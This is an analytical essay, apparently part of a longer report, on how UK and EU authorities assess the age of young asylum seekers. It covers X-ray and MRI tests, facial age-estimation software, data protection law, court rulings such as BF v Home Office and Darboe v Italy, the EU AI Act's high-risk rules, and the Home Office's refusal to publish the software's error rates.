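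The British rule requires officials to hold a refusal against someone, whereas the EU rule only allows it. But the British rule exempts people with reasonable grounds for refusing, and damaged credibility is only one factor among others. A 17-year-old with a convincing school record could still be accepted as a child under either rule. If her own word is her only evidence, she would struggle under both, because refusing makes it less credible. Mishori argues that officials should never hold a refusal against a child. Only that rule would make it easy for a frightened 16-year-old to refuse, though it would make it equally easy for an adult pretending to be a child.

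The British rule on refusal matters less for now because the Home Office has dropped its plan to use X-rays and MRI scans. The rule also covers only full assessments, not an officer's first decision at the border, where the department wants to use face estimates. The UK is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, but British judges may be slow to extend the Strasbourg court's safeguards. Solicitors Journal's *ZHB v Cardiff City Council* reports that in 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge that relied on an earlier Strasbourg ruling to contest a council's age assessment.

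### X-rays with no medical benefit

A patient with a broken wrist accepts a little radiation from an X-ray in return for better treatment, but an age test offers no such benefit. The table gives typical effective doses, a measure of the overall risk to the body, and the time it takes to receive the same dose from natural sources at the world average of about 2,400 microsieverts a year.

| Examination | Typical dose in microsieverts | Equivalent natural exposure |
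|---|---|---|
| Hand X-ray | 0.1 | About 20 minutes |
| Panoramic dental X-ray | 26 | About 4 days |
| Collarbone X-ray | 220 | About 5 weeks |
| Collarbone CT scan | 600 | About 3 months |
| MRI scan | None | None |

Radiation doses vary with the machine and its settings. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as is usually assumed, a collarbone CT scan would cause cancer in about one in 30,000 people scanned, and the risk is probably higher for teenagers. That risk is small compared with the harm of spending months in an adult prison. Radiation is still a reasonable objection to routine CT scans, but it is a weak objection to hand X-rays because they add almost no risk.

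X-rays can also harm a foetus. The EUAA says staff must take all reasonable steps to find out whether a girl may be pregnant, though she may not know or may be afraid to say. Even a quick dental X-ray can therefore begin with a question that would frighten a girl who has fled a forced marriage. The agency rules out all examinations that involve nudity.

Some professionals object less to the size of the radiation dose than to X-raying people who get no health benefit from it, which the British Dental Association considers unethical. Malmqvist and colleagues report that several European professional bodies have advised their members not to take part in medical age assessments, or have urged that such tests be only one part of a wider assessment.

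Critics also object that doctors have a duty to help patients, and that a test that ends in someone losing her protection does the opposite. Malmqvist and colleagues reply that doctors already do work that isn't aimed at health, such as certifying sick leave, and that in an age test they act more like expert witnesses than carers. But a worker chooses to ask for a sick note, while a teenager in a hospital may reasonably assume that the doctor is there to look after her. The doctor should tell her at the start who asked for the test and who will see the result. If a scan reveals an illness, she should get treatment whatever her age.

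### Is a scan less arbitrary than a glance?

A country that gives children special protection needs a way to decide whether someone without papers is a child. Malmqvist and colleagues argue that believing everyone would show trust but reward adults who lie, and that officials don't grant sick pay or university places on someone's word alone. They consider judging by appearance worse, because two officials can look at the same boy and reach different conclusions, and prejudice or a suspicious office culture can influence their judgement. A medical method at least applies the same standard to everyone.

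They also consider protecting people according to vulnerability instead of age, but reject this partly because it would be unfair to those with identity documents. Someone with a passport would lose a child's protection on turning 18, while an 18-year-old without one could still argue that she needed it.

Evidence from the British border gives reason to distrust judgements based on appearance, since social workers have found that many of the people officers classed as adults were children. But a consistent method can also make systematic errors. The Swedish analysis assumed that MRI scans of the knee would class 3% of boys and 7% of girls as adults, and it approved their use only if they were accurate enough. The best later estimate for Sweden's programme, which combined knee scans with dental X-rays, was that it classed about a third of minors as adults. By the analysis's own standard, that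 is a strong reason not to use the programme's method.

The paediatric case against these tests also rests largely on accuracy. Mishori, a family doctor, calls it unethical to use an inconclusive test to take away a child's protection. She would still allow tests as a last resort, by independent experts and with consent, which is close to what the Swedish analysis recommends. If doctors refuse to take part in any circumstances, officials will still have to decide a person's age, and may do so by eye. Refusal therefore protects children more when the alternative is a careful assessment by social workers than when it is a two-minute look at a port.

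### Photographs and data protection law

A face estimate often requires no new procedure, because officials photograph new arrivals anyway. The young woman could refuse an X-ray by walking out of the room, but she can't stop an officer from running software on a photograph he already has, and she may never know that he did.

Data protection law requires a public authority to have a lawful basis for using personal data, but that basis doesn't have to be the person's consent. The Home Office would more naturally rely on its public task of controlling immigration. Consent would be a poor basis because someone who needs the department's permission to stay can hardly refuse an age test freely. POST reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects consent to be central to any use of facial age estimation. That expectation makes sense for a games company,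 but it is harder to apply at a border, where people can't go elsewhere as easily as the company's customers can.

Without consent, other safeguards matter more. The department must use the data fairly, tell people what it is doing, collect no more than it needs and assess the risks in advance. A person can also object to the processing, though the department can override the objection if it has compelling reasons. The department could go further and let people decline the estimate without penalty. This would be much easier than letting them refuse an X-ray, because officers can already make the decision about age without software.

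Lawyers can disagree about whether an age estimate from a face deserves the stronger legal protection given to "special category" data, such as health records. Biometric data falls into this category when someone uses it to identify a person. POST concludes that age estimation generally doesn't qualify, because it doesn't identify the person.

The opposing argument is that the software turns a face into numbers, and similar numbers can be used to identify people. Cognitec, which supplies the Home Office's software, is mainly a facial recognition company. If the department kept the numbers or linked them to an identity database, the case for stronger protection would be much better. The wording of UK law favours POST's view as long as the system only estimates age, because the level of protection depends on what the data is used for. The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly and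 doesn't require that the data can be used to identify anyone.

Under stronger protection, the Home Office would have to justify its system more fully, which would help outsiders scrutinize it, but the young woman still wouldn't have a right to refuse to have her photograph analyzed. The law allows public authorities to use special category data without consent for reasons of substantial public interest, if they meet extra conditions.

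### Testing software on visa and asylum photographs

The people whose photographs are used to test the software have even less say. The leaked Home Office test that Lighthouse Reports obtained mostly used visa and residence permit photographs, and NIST also uses pictures that officials took for other purposes. Someone who sat for a visa photograph probably had no idea that it might help a government choose software to estimate asylum seekers' ages.

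UK data protection law restricts the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but is more permissive about research and statistics with proper safeguards. There is a good case that this exception covers a test that produces only error rates. Such a test also benefits the people whose ages the software will estimate. Researchers needed large collections of official photographs to find out how much worse the programs do with young people from sub-Saharan Africa. A study limited to volunteers might have missed this, since people who distrust the government are less likely to volunteer.

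Training a commercial program on the same photographs would be harder to justify, because a company would profit from the faces of people who had no real choice about being photographed. But it could also make the software fairer to people like them, and a ban would prevent that. For testing, a government can avoid much of the problem by running the programs on its own computers, as NIST does, so that no company receives the images. It should also say on the visa or asylum form that it may use photographs for testing, and let people opt out without affecting their application.

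## How can a person challenge an age estimate?

A young person who can't stop an officer from running software on her photograph can only contest the result afterwards. In the UK, she can't appeal against an initial age decision, but she can ask social workers for a fuller assessment or apply for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether officials acted lawfully. Both are difficult from a detention centre, especially if she doesn't know that software contributed to the decision.

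### One boy's challenge in the UK

On 11 March 2014, an Eritrean known as BF went to the police in Tunbridge Wells, England. He said he was 16 and had arrived that day in the back of a lorry. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (BF (Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), two immigration officers decided the same day that he was significantly over 18, and the senior one thought he was in his mid-twenties. He spent six months in immigration detention, was released on bail, and was later detained for nearly three more months.

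BF had claimed asylum in Italy the year before, and officials planned to send him back there on 6 May. He applied for judicial review on 2 May, and officials suspended the removal. A tribunal refused his application in June. Eleven days later he started a new case against the policy the officers had followed.

The Italian authorities had recorded his date of birth as 15 February 1988 and said he had given them that date. In England, he gave it as 15 February 1998. A single wrong digit or a lie in either country could explain the difference.

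Social workers from Newport, in Wales, assessed him twice in early 2015 and concluded both times that he was an adult. He challenged their assessments in court, and the council agreed to commission an independent one. The social workers who did it accepted the date of birth he had given on arrival. He then sued the Home Office for wrongful detention, and the department disputed the independent assessment. If his date of birth was right, he was 23 when the Supreme Court ruled on the policy in July 2021.

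A 16-year-old whom officers class as an adult today has much the same options. He can approach a local authority, but its social workers may agree with the officers, as Newport's did. He can also apply for judicial review, but must do so promptly and normally within three months. For that he needs a judge's permission to proceed and, realistically, a lawyer.

Judges can decide a person's age for themselves, whereas they usually review only whether an official's decision was lawful and reasonable. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that detaining an unaccompanied child beyond the strict legal limits is unlawful even if officers reasonably believed that he was an adult. A computer program's estimate that a child was 23 might therefore show that the officers' mistake was reasonable, but it wouldn't make the detention lawful.

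Such a ruling may come too late. A boy of 17 years and nine months could turn 18 before social workers finish an assessment and a judge hears his case. He could still win compensation, but he would have missed the foster care he should have had. Jha notes that a child in the adult system also loses the right to have a responsible adult present at the asylum interview and to be given more benefit of the doubt. If he gives a confused account in an adult interview, officials may keep quoting it after they accept his age.

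### Why the Supreme Court upheld the policy

BF argued that the policy was unlawful because officers who followed it would sometimes detain children. In 2019 the Court of Appeal agreed. It held that guidance was unlawful if its wording created a real risk that officers would detain more than a minimal number of children. The court said that judgements based on appearance could be wrong by five years or more, so officers should treat someone as an adult only if they looked at least 23, or perhaps 25. The Home Office adopted 25 as the threshold while it appealed.

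The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision because the guidance did not tell officers to do anything the law forbade. It told them to treat people as children or adults according to which they believed them to be. Officers would sometimes be wrong, but the judges held that ministers have no general duty to write policies that remove the risk of mistakes, and that the home secretary didn't need a policy on this point at all. A person whom officers misjudged had "the same right to apply to the courts as anyone else".

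The judges also thought that a cut-off of 23 or 25 would class many adults as children and undermine the law Parliament had passed. They noted that the policy's high threshold and its requirement for two officers already favoured the young person. The Home Office changed its guidance in January 2022 to reflect the judgment, according to the update history of UK Visas and Immigration's *Assessing age for asylum applicants* (2011).

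The legal reasoning is persuasive, since almost any rule that relies on human judgement will sometimes lead to an unlawful result. But it leaves children to correct the mistakes themselves. Jha cites three refugee organizations that counted more than 1,300 children whom officials wrongly classed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. Their count can include only children whose cases someone reviewed.

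The judgment would also make it hard to challenge the use of face estimates just because they are sometimes wrong. A challenge based on the public sector equality duty or on specific instructions looks more promising, for example if the guidance told officers to prefer an estimate to a genuine birth certificate. The Supreme Court also treated policies that unreasonably obstruct access to the courts separately. A lawyer might argue that officers obstruct access in this way if they rely on an estimate without ever telling the young person about it.

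The Home Office's own guidance could help a person challenge an age estimate. The version in force when the Court of Appeal heard BF's case required the second officer to assess the person face to face. It said a photograph "would not be sufficient" because lighting, exposure and camera quality could change how old someone looked. The department now plans to give officers an estimate based only on photographs.

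### What international bodies require

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child considered a similar case from Spain in its *Views adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2019). The case concerned N.B.F., who came from Côte d'Ivoire by small boat in January 2017 and said he was 16. The next day a hospital X-rayed his left hand and reported a bone age of "over 19 years", without giving a margin of error. Prosecutors declared him an adult that same day, and a day later a judge sent him to a detention centre to await deportation.

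The hospital had used the Greulich and Pyle atlas, which Australian prosecutors had also relied on. N.B.F. couldn't appeal against the decision made by the prosecutors in his own case. They would review it only if he produced new evidence, such as a biometric identity document or another medical test. He had no such document and couldn't afford a test.

The committee found that Spain had violated his rights. It held that a hand X-ray alone is not a suitable way to determine age, and that a young person must be able to appeal the outcome. Until the process is over, the authorities should treat the young person as a child and provide a qualified representative free of charge. The committee also rejected remedies that take too long or don't suspend a deportation.

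Spain had argued that placing N.B.F. in a children's centre might endanger the children there. The committee replied that sending a possible child to a centre for adults was riskier. That is probably right for a single boy whose age is in real doubt, but the committee didn't consider how many adults would enter children's homes if every country followed this rule. The committee cannot enforce its views, and Scoop's *Spain's Age Assessment Procedures Violate Migrant Children's Rights, UN Committee Finds* reported in October 2020 that the committee had found Spain in breach again.

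The European Court of Human Rights, which can issue binding judgments, considered the case of a young asylum seeker in *Darboe and Camara v. Italy* (2022). Italy had placed him in an overcrowded centre for adults, even though he was 17 according to his health card. A month later, officials had his wrist and hand X-rayed without telling him why, and then treated him as an adult. They didn't give him the medical report, which included no margin of error, and they never issued a formal decision he could appeal. He stayed in the adult centre for more than four months.

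The court ruled that Italy had violated his right to respect for private life. Under that right, officials must presume that an unaccompanied young migrant is a minor if he says he is. They may still assess his age if they doubt his claim, but he must have a guardian or representative, access to a lawyer, and enough information to take part in the procedure.

Strasbourg Observers (2022) notes that this was the first time the court had found a violation in an age-assessment case, and that, unlike the UN committee, the court reached no conclusion about the reliability of X-rays. The court also left that question open in its later ruling against Belgium on consent.

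The table compares these requirements with the UK's initial age decision.

| Safeguard | *N.B.F. v. Spain* | *Darboe and Camara v. Italy* | UK initial age decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment as a child during the process | Required | Presumption of being a minor | Yes, unless two officers judge him significantly over 18 |
| Help from a representative | Qualified and free | Guardian or representative, and access to a lawyer | No social worker, and usually no lawyer |
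| A way to challenge the result | Appeal | Court criticized the lack of a decision to appeal against | Judicial review only |

Home Office officers start by accepting a claim to be a child, but they can set that presumption aside on the day someone arrives, before anyone independent has spoken to him. *Darboe* came a year after the Supreme Court's ruling in *BF*, so a lawyer could ask British judges to reconsider the question. The High Court rejected a similar argument in the Cardiff case, which suggests they would be cautious.

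### Do the EU's asylum rules leave room for software?

Since June 2026, EU countries have had to follow more detailed rules under Article 25 of the Asylum Procedures Regulation. If officials doubt that an applicant is a minor, they must begin with a multidisciplinary assessment. An EU document from 2026, Statewatch's *Age assessment and representation of unaccompanied minors*, lists interviews, visual assessment, document review and psychosocial assessment among the possible methods. Officials can use a medical examination only if the multidisciplinary assessment is inconclusive. If doubt remains after that, they must assume that the applicant is a minor.

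The EUAA advises against using AI in this process until scientists have shown that it is reliable in varied settings. It also says AI "cannot be considered a lawful method", because the regulation requires "qualified professionals", a term that doesn't cover software, and no EU legislation provides for AI as a method of age assessment.

This is a strong argument against letting software assess someone's age, but a weaker one against a radiologist using software to help read a hand X-ray, because a qualified professional still does the assessment. A government might also argue that a face estimate only helps a trained assessor with the visual part of the first step. The EUAA's guide isn't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide. Even if the government is right, a face estimate alone couldn't settle someone's age, because authorities may not rely solely on physical appearance,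 according to EMN Belgium's *Ad Hoc Query on multidisciplinary age assessment procedure*.

People have less protection when they challenge an age decision than when it is being made. Fernández de Angulo (2026) criticizes Article 25 for not creating a separate right of appeal. A country may let someone challenge the age decision straight away or make her wait until she appeals against a refusal of asylum, by which time she may have turned 18. If she is granted asylum as an adult, she has no refusal to appeal against, but she may have lost the right to bring her parents to join her. The EUAA says she should be able to challenge the age decision even then.

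A mistake about someone's age in one country can also affect them in another. Fernández de Angulo writes that other EU countries will have to recognize an age decision made in line with EU law, but according to the EUAA's guide, they "may" do so. Even if recognition is optional, a wrong record can harm the person, as the date of birth recorded for BF in Italy probably did.

### Does calling the software "assistive" avoid the EU AI Act?

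The AI Act places extra duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses (European Union, 2024) covers several in migration, asylum and border control, but only "in so far as their use is permitted" by other laws. The list therefore doesn't give an asylum agency permission to estimate ages with software.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems doesn't name age estimation. The best fit is probably the entry for systems that help authorities examine asylum applications, although a government could object that age affects how officials handle a claim, not whether the person qualifies for asylum. The entry for systems that use biometric data to sort people by protected characteristics could also apply, because EU law protects people from age discrimination. The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) regards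 AI in asylum procedures as high-risk.

The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that its software is an "assistive tool" that "does not overrule human judgement". In the EU, that description would probably not be enough to avoid the high-risk rules. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk, whether or not a human is involved. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, points out that high-risk systems must have human oversight, so having it can't exempt a system from the rules.

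The European Commission gives software that scores applicants for social housing or unemployment benefits as one example of a high-risk system, because it "aids" the evaluation and materially influences the decision. An age estimate shown to an officer deciding whether someone is an adult would influence that decision in much the same way.

A developer could still try to use one of the Act's exceptions. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* lists four, which cover systems meant only to:

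- carry out a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment;
- prepare for an assessment.

The European Commission gives the example of software that adjusts the lighting in a video or marks the position of facial features, so that caseworkers can review a recording more easily. Software that estimates age goes much further, because it supplies part of the answer. A developer would have a better argument for an exemption if both officers had to record their judgements before seeing the estimate, since the software would then follow completed human work. That is also one of the safest ways to use it, so the EU shouldn't exempt it for that reason. A developer who relies on an exemption must document the reasons and register the system, according to the Act's text as reproduced by Mishcon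 de Reya.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for uses on this list is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to the newsletter datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. An agency that starts using a program before December 2027 may therefore have until 2030, unless the developer changes the program's design significantly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not yet final, and they say that only the Court of Justice can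 interpret the Act with authority.

None of this protects someone who lands at Dover, because the UK is outside the EU. Cognitec, which is based in Dresden, would have to meet the Act's requirements only for what it sells or puts into use in the EU. It is less clear whether the Act applies at the UK's border controls in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, where British officers also make initial age decisions. The Act can apply to foreign users if they use a system's output inside the EU, but it exempts some foreign authorities that work under law-enforcement agreements.

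Jha argues that the "assistive" label keeps the software outside most rules on high-risk AI. In the UK, the label matters mainly under data protection law, which gives people a right to contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. That right doesn't apply if an officer makes the final decision, but a lawyer could try to show that the officer's involvement wasn't meaningful, for instance because he had never disagreed with the software in several hundred cases.

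### What someone needs to contest an estimate

A boy who is told only that a computer estimated his age at 23 can do little except deny it. The table lists what his lawyer should ask for.

| Information | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Every photograph the officers took, with each estimate | Bad light or a turned head, or a lower estimate that nobody mentioned |
| The program's name, version and settings | Whether published test results apply to it |
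| Its error rates for people of his sex and region, near 18, in similar photographs | How often it makes this mistake with people like him |
| The challenge age | Whether the officers followed their own rule |
| The officers' notes, with times | Whether they had made up their minds before they saw the estimate |

The software version matters because two programs from the same company can perform very differently, as NIST's results for Neurotechnology showed. The Home Office has also revised its instructions on assessing age five times since March 2025, so the lawyer needs to find out which version the officers were following.

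An invented example shows why error rates for similar people matter. Suppose the challenge age is 22, and in a general test the program puts 5% of 16-year-olds and 85% of 25-year-olds above it. An estimate above 22 is then 17 times as likely for a 25-year-old as for a 16-year-old. If a judge thought beforehand that a boy was equally likely to be 16 or 25, that estimate would raise the probability that he is 25 to 94%. But if the program puts 30% of 16-year-olds and 95% of 25-year-olds above 22 when it is tested on webcam photographs of boys and young men from his region, the estimate is only about three times as likely at 25, and the probability falls to 76%.

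In the UK, the photograph and the estimate are the boy's personal data, so he can request copies. The Home Office normally has a month to respond, and can refuse if disclosure would harm immigration control. He can't request error rates this way because they aren't his personal data. His lawyer could obtain them in a judicial review, where public authorities have a duty to explain their decisions candidly, but would have to start the case without knowing how strong it was.

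It would be simpler to put this information in the decision letter. The EUAA wants such letters to give the reasons for the decision, the experts' qualifications and the margin of error of any medical method. If the experts disagree, the authority should record why it preferred one conclusion to another. British officers could do the same whenever they use an estimate.

The EUAA also recommends a British social-work practice called a "minded to" meeting. Before deciding, assessors tell the young person what they are inclined to conclude and let him respond. Young people have won judicial reviews because assessors skipped this step. At the border, the meeting might take ten minutes. An officer could tell the young person that the software estimated his age at 23, ask whether he had been ill or gone without sleep, and take another photograph after he had rested.

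The Information Commissioner's Office has warned websites that age estimation can be unfair if users can't challenge the result, according to POST. A wrong estimate can do far more harm to an asylum seeker than to someone trying to open a gaming account.

### What the Home Office has refused to release

Nobody can yet obtain the official error rates for people like that boy. The Home Office refused a freedom of information request from Lighthouse Reports for its internal evaluation, arguing that the public benefits if officials can discuss the plan in a "safe space" without outside interference. Lighthouse Reports later obtained a leaked copy.

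Officials need some privacy to discuss options frankly, and they might write blander advice if they expected to see it in a newspaper. That justifies withholding their advice, but not measurements of how often a program is wrong. British law draws a similar distinction. Once the government has made a policy decision, it can't use the exemption for policy-making to withhold the statistics that informed it. Before the Home Office chose a supplier, it could reasonably have said that it was still deciding how to use the software, but it has since signed a contract and announced that officers will use the software at the border in 2027.

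In October 2026 Foxglove said that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, was also refusing to publish the impact assessments, but it didn't report her reasons. These documents should show what risks the department expected and how it planned to reduce them. Some details could reasonably stay secret, such as anything that would help adults fool the software, but publishing the share of 16- and 17-year-olds it classes as adults wouldn't help anyone do that.

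Lawyers can cite the leaked report, but it is from April 2025 and doesn't name the companies, so the Home Office could reply that the report's figures describe another program or an older version. The Home Office could settle this by publishing results for the version its officers will use.
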